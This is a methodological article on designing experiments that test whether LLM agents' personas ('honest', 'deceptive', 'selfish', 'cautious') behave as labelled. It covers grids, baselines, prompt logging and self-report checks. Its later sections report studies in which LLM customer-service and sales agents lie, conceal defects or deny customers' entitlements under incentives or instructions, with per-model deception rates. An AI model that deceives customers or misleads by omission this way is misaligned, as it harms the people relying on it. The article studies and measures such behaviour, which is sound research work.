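| Model | Two smallest scales (no payoff above 1) | Eight larger scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
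| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

A study that used only ordinary whole-number payoffs would have found that the personas behaved as labelled in Claude and Gemini. But with payoffs below 1, the "selfish" agents in both models cooperated more than the "cooperative" ones. In Qwen and Grok, the "selfish" agents cooperated more at both ends of the payoff range.

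These reversals might not mean that the models ignored their personas. The game's payoffs were stated as penalties, which the agent was supposed to minimise. Han and colleagues count Option B as cooperation. If both players choose B, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both choose Option A, each gets 6. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. Option A therefore gives a player the lower penalty whatever the other player chooses.

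Suppose an agent mistakes the numbers for rewards. Option B then always gives the larger reward, 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0, but both players do better if both choose A than if both choose B. The table is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two options have swapped roles. A selfish agent that misread the numbers would choose B and be scored as cooperative, while a cooperative agent that misread them would choose A and be scored as selfish. The study would report a reversal even though both agents acted as labelled.

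There is some reason to suspect misreading. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues disclosed this flaw, which came from the FAIRGAME templates. Huynh and colleagues also suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising penalties by mistake in Vietnamese at the smallest scale. Han and colleagues suggest other explanations too, including the way models process decimals and differences in how companies train them, and say that their design can't separate the explanations. They checked that the recorded penalties matched the table, but note that this does not test whether the models understood the game.

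Testing on the grid revealed a failure that testing a few ordinary conditions would have missed, but it couldn't show the cause. A natural next step would be to use the grid to choose two canonical cases, one with a reversal and one without, then let the agents write out their reasoning and ask them in separate runs which outcome is best for the player.

Whether rescaling should leave behaviour unchanged also depends on the persona's written rule. An expected-value agent and a loss-weighted agent should both behave the same at any scale, as long as the level below which they count an outcome as a loss is rescaled too. A deceptive agent that values each lie at an extra 5 points should change its behaviour. Its threshold is 0.375 when G = 10 and F = 30, but falls to about 0.251 when both are multiplied by 100, because the 5 points then hardly matter.

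### Choosing the levels

Adding levels to a grid doesn't help if they all fall on the same side of a threshold. Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game in which three players each decided whether to put 10 points into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided it equally. With a multiplier of r, a player who contributes 10 points gets back 10r/3 from that contribution, a loss of about 6.3 points at the lowest multiplier and 0.3 at the highest. Contributing earns a player more than it loses only when r is above 3, so all three multipliers are below the threshold.

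The agents contributed more as the multiplier rose. The "selfish" ones contributed at most about 2% of the time, which fits the label at all three levels. But an agent that treated "selfish" as an order never to contribute would have behaved the same way. A fourth level, such as r = 3.5, would have distinguished such an agent from a selfish one, which should then contribute everything it can.

Suppose the grid for the reporting game has 11 levels of p from 0 to 1, and G and F each take the values 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. The 25 combinations of G and F contain only nine different ratios, and an expected-value agent's choice at a given p depends only on that ratio. Repeating a ratio tests whether scale affects behaviour but adds no new thresholds. In 11 of the grid's 275 conditions, a lie and a true report have the same average payoff, so the tie-break rule has to cover them.

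### What the designs cost

The full grid has 11 × 5 × 5 = 275 conditions. With three personas, three wordings of each and 20 runs per wording, each condition takes 180 runs. The full grid takes 49,500 runs, and four canonical cases take 720. A no-persona baseline with 20 runs per condition adds 5,500 runs to the grid and 80 to the canonical cases.

Each run can cost very little. Han and colleagues collected 40,000 decisions per model, at a cost ranging from US$3.68 for GPT-5.4 Nano to US$67 for Grok 4.20. The whole project cost less than US$160. At those rates, 49,500 decisions would cost roughly US$5 to US$83. But their agents wrote no reasoning, producing only about two tokens (words or fragments of words) per decision. Larger models, or agents that reason at length, would cost far more.

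Interpreting the results is often harder than paying for them. No one will read 49,500 answers, and a large grid produces some apparent failures by chance. If a persona's true adherence rate were 95% in every condition, about four of the 275 conditions would still show a rate of 80% or less in 20 runs. With four canonical cases, such a false alarm would be rare. The researcher can check whether neighbouring conditions show the same failure, or rerun the suspicious ones.

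Adding runs per condition gives a more precise adherence rate at the conditions tested, while adding conditions can reveal failures elsewhere. If the agent in the earlier table had made 10,000 runs at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the researcher would know its adherence rate at those two values very precisely but still not know that it fails at 0.3.

### Designs between the two

#### Random samples

A researcher who can't run all 275 conditions could draw 60 of them at random, which takes 10,800 runs. If the persona fails in 5% of the conditions, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those failures. Because the draw is random, she can also use the sample's average adherence rate to estimate the average for the whole grid. But random draws can cluster, so a sample might contain several conditions with p near 0.9 and none with p near 0.3.

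To sample conditions, a researcher has to state what she is sampling from, which is useful in itself. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024), by Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, proposes making this a general practice, called integrative experiment design (cited in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, 2026). Researchers first describe the space of possible experiments on a question, then sample from it, so that results from different conditions can be compared and theories have to predict all of them. For personas, the space would include the ranges of G, F and p, and perhaps the wordings, languages and models.

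#### Latin hypercubes

A Latin hypercube spreads the sample more evenly. To choose 60 conditions, the researcher divides the range of each factor into 60 equal slices, takes one value from each slice, and matches the values of the different factors at random. The 60 conditions then include 60 different values each of p, G and F. A full grid with that many levels would need 216,000 conditions.

Latin hypercube sampling works well for factors that vary continuously and for finding roughly where behaviour changes. Random matching can still produce a poor design, such as one where high fines occur mostly with high detection probabilities, so researchers often generate many Latin hypercubes and keep one whose points lie far apart. If gains and fines range from 1 to 10,000, it also makes sense to slice them on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise about 90% of the values will be above 1,000.

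#### Refining near a threshold

If the aim is to find the value of p at which an agent stops lying, most levels in a dense grid are wasted, because the agent behaves the same just above and below them. An adaptive design, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes as changing later parts of an experiment in response to earlier results, can concentrate runs near the threshold. The researcher could start with p = 0 and p = 1, then test the midpoint. If the agent mostly lies there, she tests 0.75 next, and otherwise 0.25. Seven such steps narrow the threshold to an interval of less than 0.01, whereas a grid with a spacing of 0.01 needs 101 levels.

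This method assumes that the agent switches only once. If an agent tells the truth at 0.2, lies again at 0.4 and tells the truth from 0.5 upwards, halving the interval will find one of the switches and miss the others. Noise can also make the search continue in the wrong half of the interval when the agent lies about half the time. If the researcher had instead added levels only around the predicted threshold, the agent in the earlier table would have lied at every level between 0.2 and 0.3, and she would have learned only that its threshold was somewhere else. It seems safest to begin with a coarse sweep, then add levels both where theory predicts a switch and where the agent switched. She should set the rule for adding levels in advance, so that she doesn't keep testing until the results look good.

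#### Covering arrays

Covering arrays come from software testing, where a fault often depends on the combination of two settings. The most common kind pairs every level of each factor with every level of every other factor at least once. For 11 levels of p and 5 each of G and F, the minimum is 55 conditions, because p and G have 55 combinations and each condition contains only one of them.

A design that reaches this minimum is easy to build. The researcher lists all 55 combinations of p and G, numbers the levels of each factor, and adds the two level numbers to choose the level of F, going back to the first level after the fifth. Each p and each G then occurs with all five fines. With 180 runs per condition, the design takes 9,900 runs, a fifth of the full grid.

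If an agent fails whenever p = 0.5 and F = 10, whatever the gain, this design is certain to include a condition where it fails. But that condition also has a particular G, so the researcher needs further runs to find out which factors cause the failure. The design can also miss failures that depend on all three factors. For example, an expected-value agent might fail only at p = 0.3, G = 40 and F = 80, where a lie gains just 4 points on average, which the agent has trouble calculating. The design includes only 55 of the 275 possible combinations, so a combination picked without regard to the design has an 80% chance of being missed.

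This is a serious limitation in the reporting game, because the break-even point depends on p, G and F together. A small error of judgement is therefore likely to change the agent's report only at particular combinations of all three. A covering array is better suited to factors that should not matter under the written rule, such as the order of the options, the language or the type of product, because it can check many pairs of settings for unexpected effects with relatively few test conditions.

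### Textbook versions of a task

In experiments with language models, "canonical" can also mean the textbook version of a task, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma told as a story about two suspects under interrogation. A model's training data probably includes this story and the usual advice about it many times, so its answer may repeat that material and depend little on the payoffs in the prompt.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues encountered this problem while writing their prompts. Words such as "opponent", "cooperate" and "strategies" led the models to bring up familiar game-theory scenarios instead of reasoning about the payoffs they had been given. The researchers changed "opponent" to "other player" and labelled the two choices with neutral letters. They argue that the models can't have memorised the 320 new games, since nobody had run them with people. The models therefore couldn't have copied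 human results for those games, but they could still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from the order of its payoffs and apply a general rule about it.

The textbook version matters for personas because a model may also know how a "selfish" or "cooperative" player is supposed to behave in a famous game. To test for this, a researcher can pair each textbook task with a counterfactual version that keeps the payoffs and structure but replaces the familiar content with invented content. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two suspects might become two growers of a fictional crop who decide separately whether to open a water gate. The researcher can also vary whether the prompt names the game. Varying both gives four variants of every condition.

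If a persona acts as labelled in the textbook version but not in the invented one, its behaviour may depend on recognising the task. The invented version may also just be harder to understand, so the researcher should check that the model can work out the payoffs in that version when it has no persona. If the persona acts as labelled in both versions, the researcher can rule out that its behaviour depends on the familiar story, but it may still depend on a more abstract memory of how such games are usually played.

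A hand-picked canonical case can use unfamiliar content instead of a textbook task. The prediction stays clear, and the model is less likely to recite a memorized answer.

### Matching the design to the claim

The researcher should write down the claim she wants to make, then choose the smallest design that could show it is false. The table applies this to the reporting game, using 180 runs per condition.

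| Claim | Suitable design | Conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest persona tells the truth even when a lie is free | Canonical cases | 4 | 720 |
| The agent stops lying near the break-even point | Sweep of p with G and F fixed | 11 | 1,980 |
| No pair of settings reliably makes the persona fail | Covering array | 55 | 9,900 |
| The persona acts as labelled in most conditions within these ranges | Random sample or Latin hypercube | 60 | 10,800 |
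| The effect of detection risk depends on the gain and the fine in the predicted way | Dense grid | 275 | 49,500 |

The designs also work well in sequence. If an "honest" agent lies in half its runs at p = 0, it would be better to rewrite the persona before running a grid of 275 conditions, which would mostly describe the same failure in more detail. If the agent passes the canonical cases, the researcher can use a sweep or a sample to look for failures elsewhere, then run any failing conditions more times and read the answers closely.

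Even a dense grid supports claims only about the range it covers, so any statement of coverage has to give that range. If Han and colleagues had started their scales at 0.25 instead of 0.01, they would still have had eight scales up to 1,000, but would have found no reversal in Claude or Gemini between the small and large scales.

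## Running the test and checking the prompts

A persona may seem to make no difference because a bug kept its text out of the prompt, or because the agent misread the fine or picked whichever option came first. The researcher can rule out most of these explanations with little effort if she plans the checks before the main runs.

### Freezing and logging the prompts

Before collecting data, the researcher should fix the persona texts, the game template, the conditions, the model version and settings, the code that reads the answers, and the rules for excluding runs. If she rewords a persona every time it fails, the final version will pass partly because she kept trying until one did. This is a form of circular analysis, which means using the same data to make a choice and to test it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) took explicit measures against it in *Propensity Inference*, a study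 of unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. Ren and colleagues chose their prompt instructions using 162 scenarios, then scored the chosen versions on 477 others.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, show how to prove a protocol came before the results. They entered five automated players in GLEE, a live competition in which agents bargain, negotiate and try to persuade each other. Before seeing any results from their persuasion experiment, they froze its protocol and recorded a timestamped hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. They later registered five deviations from the protocol, each timestamped before its outcome. The timestamps let readers check whether a change came before or after the result, though they don't prevent changes.

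The log should contain the full text that each agent received, not just a template and a note of which persona the program was supposed to insert. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) logged the system prompts, user messages, tool calls and outputs for all 13,590 of their scenarios. The log should also include the settings. For one model that Ren and colleagues tested, the saved records list reasoning as switched on, but the program switched it off by default. Nobody had saved the options used to launch the runs, so Ren and colleagues couldn't establish whether reasoning had been on.

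### Checking what each agent received

When Galat and Rizoiu compared their players' behaviour with the design, they found three faults:

- For 54 minutes, players that should have used persuasive wording sent the standard template.
- For about 32 hours, a rule that should have fixed one of the main player's negotiation settings did not fire, so that player used random values meant for the four test players.
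- For 94 minutes, a new rule that should have made the main player recommend bad products as well as good ones did not fire.

All three faults occurred because the program passed the name of the experimental group instead of the variant to play. Such a fault is easy to miss because the player keeps making legal moves. These players followed fixed rules and no language model chose their moves, so the faults are not evidence about personas. But they show that a treatment can fail to reach its target for more than a day, even in an experiment with a frozen protocol.

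A persona experiment can fail in the same way. For example, a program might store a persona as "risk_averse" but look it up as "risk-averse", find nothing and insert an empty string. Every agent labelled "risk-averse" would then have no persona, and the researcher would conclude that the persona has no effect.

Galat and Rizoiu now catch these faults with a script that replays recorded game inputs through the live program. For each experimental group, the script checks the output message, how often the player recommends bad products, and whether the rules match the frozen version. In a persona experiment, a replay should confirm that each persona prompt contains the whole persona text, that the baseline prompts contain none of it, and that every prompt has the correct G, F and p and the intended order of options. The replay needs to use the live program because a separate test copy may not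 have the same bugs.

The researcher should also test the personas over the same period, in random order. In the GLEE competition, the same opponents' acceptance of near-equal offers fell from 45% to 33% within 18 hours, so a strategy tested a day later would have looked worse even if it were just as good. Language models can also change when a provider updates them. Ren and colleagues lost their original access to six models partway through their project and avoided comparing results from the old and new providers.

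### Choosing the baseline

The researcher should run the no-persona baseline in every condition, alongside the personas. They also need to check the text left in the prompt once the persona is removed, because it can hide an effect.

In one experiment, Ren and colleagues used a baseline profile of a user who "prefers low-risk, safe options" and is security-conscious. Adding a cautious persona to this profile seemed to have no effect in any of eight models. But the baseline agents had already chosen the safe option on all 30 risk questions, so the persona could not make them more careful. The researchers then deleted the two clauses about risk and safety and tested six open models. Without the clauses, the cautious persona cut those models' choices of vivid colours by 9.9 to 45.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 points at most when the clauses were present.

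In the reporting game, a system prompt that calls the model "a trustworthy assistant" could also hide the effect of an honest persona. Deleting the persona shortens the prompt, so it seems best to run two baselines, one with the persona deleted and one with a neutral description of about the same length.

### Rewording the persona and reordering the options

A persona's effect may depend on one particular phrase, so before the test the researcher should write several versions of the persona prompt with the same meaning, and then report the results for each. For example, if three wordings of an honest persona produce 19, 18 and 5 true reports in 20 runs each, the pooled rate is 70%, but the separate rates are 95%, 90% and 25%.

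In their main experiment, Zaman and colleagues varied one sentence in the system prompt, from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission, and used a single wording for each condition. They then tried three paraphrases of each version in two of their six environments, and the sentence's effect stayed within 20% of its original size. This is reassuring for those two environments, but they did not run the check in the other four.

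A model may pick the first option more often, whatever it says. If the true report always comes first, an agent that always picks the first option will appear perfectly honest. Putting the true report second in half of the runs reduces that agent's score to 50%. A model may also pick one label more often, such as "1" over "2", so the researcher should swap the labels independently of the order. This gives four formats, so 20 runs per wording allow five runs in each.

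The researcher can also compare the main effects with the effects of rewording and reordering. If swapping the options changes the rate of lying by 15 percentage points, a 10-point difference between two personas is not impressive. Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study to include a similar comparison, varying six strategic and six non-strategic features of the environment.

### Repeats, refusals and invalid answers

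Repeated runs show how often an agent lies in a given condition only if its answers can vary. At a very low temperature, the setting that controls randomness, twenty runs of one prompt produce nearly identical answers, so testing more wordings of the prompt would be more informative than adding runs.

Some runs will produce neither a true nor a false report. Suppose that in 100 runs a "deceptive" agent files 45 false reports and 25 true ones, refuses 20 times, and gives 10 answers that the program can't read. Its adherence rate over valid runs is 45 out of 70, or 64%. If the researcher counted refusals as true reports, the rate would fall to 50%. The researcher should report all four counts, because a reader couldn't tell from either rate that the model refused a fifth of the time, which may reflect its safety training more than its reading of the persona. Galat and Rizoiu report similar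 counts for their persuasion experiment, in which 7,372 of 7,391 assigned games had complete histories and none contained an invalid action.

Some experiments don't sample answers from the model. Instead, they read the probability that it assigns to each permitted answer, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. This makes invalid answers harder to see, because the rescaled result looks valid however much probability was discarded. Ren and colleagues checked how much this was. It was usually under 2%, but in the worst case it was 82.2%, with only 17.8% on the permitted answers.

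### Checking that the incentive arrived

The incentive needs the same checks as the persona. The log shows whether the prompt contained the right gain, fine and detection probability, but not whether the model understood them. The researcher can test its understanding in separate runs by asking what the agent would earn from an undetected lie, or which report has the higher average payoff. In an investment task, Ren and colleagues found that models identified the more volatile of two funds 99% of the time and the one with the higher expected return 89% of the time.

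A behavioural check is also useful, because a model may calculate a payoff correctly and still not act on it. In the bargaining environment of Zaman and colleagues, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to the value each reports for them. The penalty for misreporting was 0, 80 or 250 points, and the 250-point penalty always exceeded what an agent could gain by exaggerating. At that level, five models with reasoning almost stopped misreporting, while Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without reasoning, barely changed its behaviour. If a persona run on Llama had ignored the penalty, the persona prompt would not have been the cause.

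How the prompt expresses an incentive may also matter. Zaman and colleagues distinguish incentives that change the reward structure from those that only restate, in words, an objective the agent already has. The table gives the average strength of each incentive across the six models. Strength is measured as a slope, meaning how steeply manipulation changed from one level of the incentive to the next, ignoring direction. The last column gives the same measure for the sentence that banned or permitted manipulation.

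| Environment | Type of incentive | Slope for the incentive | Slope for the ban or permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Penalty for a misstated value | 0.250 | 0.112 |
| Committee | Competition to win or lose | 0.181 | 0.327 |
| Inbox triage | Restated performance metric | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Village commons | Restated objective | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Debate | Restated objective | 0.014 | 0.007 |
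| Sales | Restated objective | 0.010 | 0.026 |

Zaman and colleagues conclude that the stated incentives were inert, with effects 2.3 to 18 times smaller than those of the structural ones. Before running inbox triage, they predicted a slope below 0.10 for it, which counts in their favour.

However, they warn that the slopes are not directly comparable between environments, and the conclusion depends on comparing them. No environment had both kinds of incentive, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the tasks. The pattern is much less clear when each incentive is compared with the sentence giving a ban or permission in the same environment. The incentive had 2.2 times the effect of that sentence in bargaining, but only 0.55 times in the committee and 0.76 times in inbox triage, where the incentive was merely stated.

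The averages also hide differences between models. In inbox triage, the stated incentive had a slope of 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4, but no more than 0.042 for the other four models. In slides presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Zaman and colleagues claim that telling a model "You are graded on accuracy" does nothing, which seems too strong given these differences.

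The bargaining result is still good evidence that a well-specified penalty can change behaviour. The models could only have learned of that penalty from text, so the important difference is probably whether the text states how large the penalty is for a particular action. In the reporting game, "detection would be very costly" is therefore a poor substitute for F = 30. A researcher could measure how much the difference matters by running both versions in the same game, with everything else unchanged.

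### Why self-report is a weak check

The easiest way to check a persona is to ask the agent about it. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, required every model to pass a personality questionnaire before using it in simulated societies of a hundred agents. He warns that a persona that passes the questionnaire may not persist through a long interaction. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, argue more generally that evaluations should test what models do under realistic pressure, not only what they claim they would do.

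Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, measured the gap between models' predictions about people and their behaviour when playing personas. They used the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player chooses how much to return. The researchers asked three open models to predict how attributes such as age, political views and openness would affect trust, then had the same models play the first player as 50 personas. If a model predicted that older people would send more, its older personas should have sent more.

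The researchers compared the predicted and actual order of the groups for nine attributes, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. When the question did not mention the game, the median correlation was 0.80 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 70B got the order of the age groups exactly backwards. Explaining the game first lowered the median to 0.40 for Gemma and Llama 8B and left it almost unchanged, at 0.50, for Llama 70B.

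Asking the models how many dollars each group would send gave medians of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.00. Mannekote and colleagues argue that this question produces more accurate rankings, but the medians support that only for Gemma, and only slightly. The question also led the models to exaggerate. For openness, the share of variation they expected the trait to explain differed from the actual share by 54 to 56 percentage points.

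These models are old and small, and some attributes have so few levels that a perfect or reversed order could easily occur by chance. The questions were also about groups of people, not the agent's own persona. So the study is only indirect evidence about asking an agent whether it is risk-averse. It does suggest that a model can give a plausible account of how a trait affects behaviour and yet role-play the trait differently.

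Ren and colleagues tested the link more directly by collecting reports and choices from the same prompts. A prompt described the user's attitude to something such as risk, and stated that the user had no preference on an unrelated matter such as colour. The model then either reported which preference the prompt stated or chose between two options for the user. In 777 of 800 comparisons, it reported the lack of preference with at least 90% accuracy. In 515 of those 777 (66%), its choice on the unrelated matter still shifted noticeably when the prompt changed the user's attitude to risk. The share across all 800 comparisons was 67%, so an accurate report was almost no evidence that the choices were stable. The 23 comparisons with less accurate reports were more informative, since the choices shifted in all of them.

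### Checking that only one trait changed

A researcher who changes a persona from cautious to risk-seeking usually wants to attribute any change in behaviour to risk. That requires selective control, meaning that the persona changes the target behaviour and leaves unrelated choices alone. Ren and colleagues tested it by changing the user's attitude to risk while asking the model to make unrelated choices, such as a tangerine or a pewter phone case. They repeated the test with three versions of the prompt:

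- The bare version mentioned only the attitude to risk.
- The directional version added a colour preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- The neutral version added that the user "has no consistent leaning in colour saturation".

Ren and colleagues measured the change in choices by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two options, this is the difference in the probability of choosing one of them. If a risk-seeking user gets the tangerine case 70% of the time and a cautious user gets it 50% of the time, the distance is 0.20. They counted a choice as shifting when the distance was above 0.15.

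They calculated the distance separately for each order and labelling of the options, then averaged the results. Suppose the risk-seeking persona raises the share of answers choosing tangerine by 30 percentage points when tangerine is listed first, and lowers it by 30 when tangerine is listed second. Pooling the answers first would give a distance of zero, even though the persona changed the answers in both orders. Averaging the two distances gives 0.30.

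The main test covered five open models and 477 synthetic worlds, invented decision problems where risk should not affect the unrelated choice. With a stated preference, the choice shifted in 0% to 3.6% of the worlds, depending on the model, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% with stated neutrality. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The exact threshold matters little, since the choice still shifted in 27% to 60% of the worlds under neutrality when the threshold was 0.50.

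The 477 worlds reuse only 40 question texts, which limits their variety. But the researchers found the same pattern on 160 new questions, where 51% to 81% shifted when the prompt declared neutrality on the unrelated matter and almost none did when it stated a preference. When the prompt didn't mention the matter, 67% to 93% shifted, so declaring neutrality helped only modestly.

The good result for stated preferences is less impressive than it looks, because a model can pass by choosing whatever the prompt names. The neutral version removes this shortcut. In that version, the user's attitude to risk must not change how often the model picks each colour, but the split need not be even.

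A model forced to choose for an indifferent user has to break the tie somehow, and the attitude to risk may be the only other information it has. Ren and colleagues tested whether this explains the shift in colour choices by letting the models answer that the user was indifferent, and the results on colour were mixed. Qwen2.5-32B gave that answer almost every time, its colour choices stopped shifting, and its risk persona kept its full effect on risky decisions. Gemma-2-27B's colour choices shifted as much as before. OLMo-2-32B's stopped shifting, but its risk persona lost 87% of its effect on risky decisions. Forced choice therefore seems to explain the problem in some models but not in others, and an experimenter who uses it still gets the unwanted shift in her data.

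### How a colour label changed a risk effect

The shift becomes a practical problem when an irrelevant detail appears in the task itself. Ren and colleagues gave the models 60 choices between a volatile fund and a stable one. They told the models in the prompt that the user had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours were random. They estimated the risk effect as the rate at which risk-seeking personas chose the volatile fund, minus the rate for cautious personas.

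The average effect across five models was 0.977 without colours and 0.950 when the volatile fund had a vivid label and the stable fund a muted one. Swapping the labels reduced the effect to 0.695, a drop of 25.5 percentage points, although the funds were the same. This is probably because a risk-seeking persona also makes the model more likely to choose vivid colours. After the swap, the vivid label is on the stable fund, so the colour preference offsets part of the persona's effect on risk.

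The table shows that results vary widely around the average. It also shows how often each model correctly reported that the user had no colour preference.

| Model | Drop in the risk effect (percentage points) | Correct reports of neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 53.6 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.9 | 97.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25.6 | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 100.0% |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | 64.6% |

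Self-reports would have been a poor guide here too. Qwen3's self-reports of neutrality were almost perfect, yet it was one of the two models that the labels affected most. Mistral showed hardly any distortion despite having the worst self-reports.

Leaving the colours out is better than counterbalancing them, a common way to handle an irrelevant cue. Counterbalancing here means using each colour pairing half the time and averaging the results. This removes the dependence on one pairing, but it doesn't recover the original effect. The average of 0.950 and 0.695 is about 0.82, well below the 0.977 that the models showed without colours.

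Instructions are a less reliable fix. In a comparison using GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, Ren and colleagues told the models not to let the persona affect unrelated choices. This contained the unwanted influence in only 5 of 31 cases. Limiting the persona to decisions about risk or money, and adding that the user otherwise has ordinary, understated tastes, contained it in 23. But that instruction gives the user a preference for plain things instead of leaving their other tastes neutral, and stated preferences can have side effects. In some open models, a stated preference for muted colours also weakened the risk persona's effect on risky decisions.

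The researchers also tried blocking the model's attention to the persona text while it compared the options. This cut the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88% but removed nearly all of the persona's intended effect as well.

For the reporting game, the simplest precaution is to remove details irrelevant to the report, such as colours, brand names or a description of the customer. The researcher can then ask a few unrelated questions in separate runs, such as which typeface the agent would use, and check that the answers stay the same when the persona changes from honest to deceptive. She should also ask questions about risk that involve no lying, to check whether the honest persona has made the agent more cautious.

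## Honest and deceptive personas

Counting false reports is not enough to score an honest or deceptive persona, because an agent can say something false by mistake or mislead someone using only true sentences.

### False statements, lies and omissions

A statement is false if it contradicts the facts, whether or not the agent knows it. It is a lie if the agent knows it is false. A misleading omission leaves out information the listener needs, so that she forms a false belief even if every sentence is true. In the reporting game, calling a defective product "sound" is a false statement, but it is a lie only if the agent knows about the defect. If the game allowed free text, an agent could truthfully write "this product passed its spring inspection" and leave out a defect that appeared in summer.

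These distinctions can change a score a lot. Suppose an "honest" agent writes free-text reports on 100 defective products. In separate runs with nothing at stake, the researcher asks the same model whether each product is defective, and it gets 10 wrong. Ten of the reports contain a false claim, but four of those are about products the model got wrong in the separate runs, which leaves six lies. Another 15 reports, all on products it got right, make no false claim but omit the defect. The rate of false statements is 10%, while the lie rate is 6 out of the 90 products the model got right, or about 7%. Counting omissions, the agent misled the reader in 21 of those 90 reports, or about 23%.

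The persona's written rule determines whether a test should count only lies or omissions as well. An agent that follows the rule "Never state anything you know to be false" will have a lie rate of zero but may still omit facts. A rule that requires the agent to disclose every known defect forbids both lies and omissions.

*AI-LIEDAR* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave agents goals that conflicted with telling the truth, such as selling a product with a hidden fault, and had them talk to a simulated customer. A judge model classified each conversation as truthful, a partial lie (concealment or evasion) or falsification. In scenarios about material gain, deleting the sentence that gave GPT-4o a reason to lie raised the share of its conversations judged truthful from 37.5% to 70%. Falsification fell from 13.3% to 8.3%, so a score that counted only false claims would have missed most of the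 change.

Researchers can also score the listener's beliefs. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play roles such as a seller describing a house. They measured "belief misalignment", or how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before. Across 60 dialogues, this measure correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

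But belief misalignment scores are easy to misread, because the paper rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The raw score is negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth, so if the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means no net change. The paper's average of 0.41 for models with no instruction to deceive would then mean that listeners ended up slightly better informed. It seems safest to score what the agent said separately from what the listener believed, because a persona is responsible only for what the agent said.

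### The hardest test for each label

The stronger the incentive to lie, the harder the test of an honest persona. In the reporting game, that incentive is strongest when p = 0 and G is as large as the range allows. The test is harder still if the agent can write free text, because it can then get most of the gain by not mentioning the defect.

The hardest test for a deceptive persona depends on how the researcher interprets the label. A compulsive deceiver should lie even at p = 1, where every lie receives the full fine. An agent that values deception for its own sake should still lie when p is slightly above the break-even probability, where lying loses it points on average. An opportunistic deceiver never has to lie at a loss, so its main obstacle is that developers train most models to be honest. Its hardest test therefore uses a model that rarely lies without a persona, in a condition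 where lying carries no penalty.

### Checking that the agent knew better

KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, checks what a model knows before scoring any lies. The model plays a customer-service agent in one of eight domains, from shop refunds and cancelled subscriptions to health insurance and debt collection. Each of the 112 cases has a written policy and a customer record. In 64 cases, the policy favours the customer, but the company would prefer a different outcome. The other 48, in which the company is right to deny the request, test whether the model and the judge can tell a justified denial from a false one.

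Before the conversation, the same model reads the policy, the record, and a note that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. It then states what the customer is entitled to. The main deception rate covers only dialogues from the 64 cases that favour the customer, and only those where the model stated the entitlement correctly. Among the 16 models with published pass rates, accuracy on these 64 cases ranged from 89% to 100%.

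The agent then talks to a simulated customer under one of three private instructions:

- The honest control tells it to resolve the request accurately and according to policy.
- The incentive version tells it, for example, that the company is under pressure to cut cash refunds and will count each one against the agent's record. It never mentions lying.
- The instructed version tells it to deny the remedy and invent a plausible reason, and gives sample replies to imitate.

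A judge model reads each dialogue and has to quote the false claim. A program counts the lie only if the quotation matches something the agent wrote. The judge's labels matched human labels on 93% of the 60 items checked.

The table gives deception rates for eight of the eighteen models, averaged over customers with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

| Model | Honest control | Incentive alone | Instructed to deceive |
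|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 23.8% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Across all eighteen models, the lying rate was about 24% with the incentive alone and 69% with the instruction. Thirteen models lied more than 80% of the time when instructed, while the other five did so 0% to 37% of the time.

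The same score from a deceptive persona can therefore mean different things for different models. Lying in half of its dialogues would be a large effect for a "deceptive" MiniMax-M2.7 agent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied that often without being told to. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, even detailed instructions with examples produced almost no lies, so a one-word label would probably not produce more.

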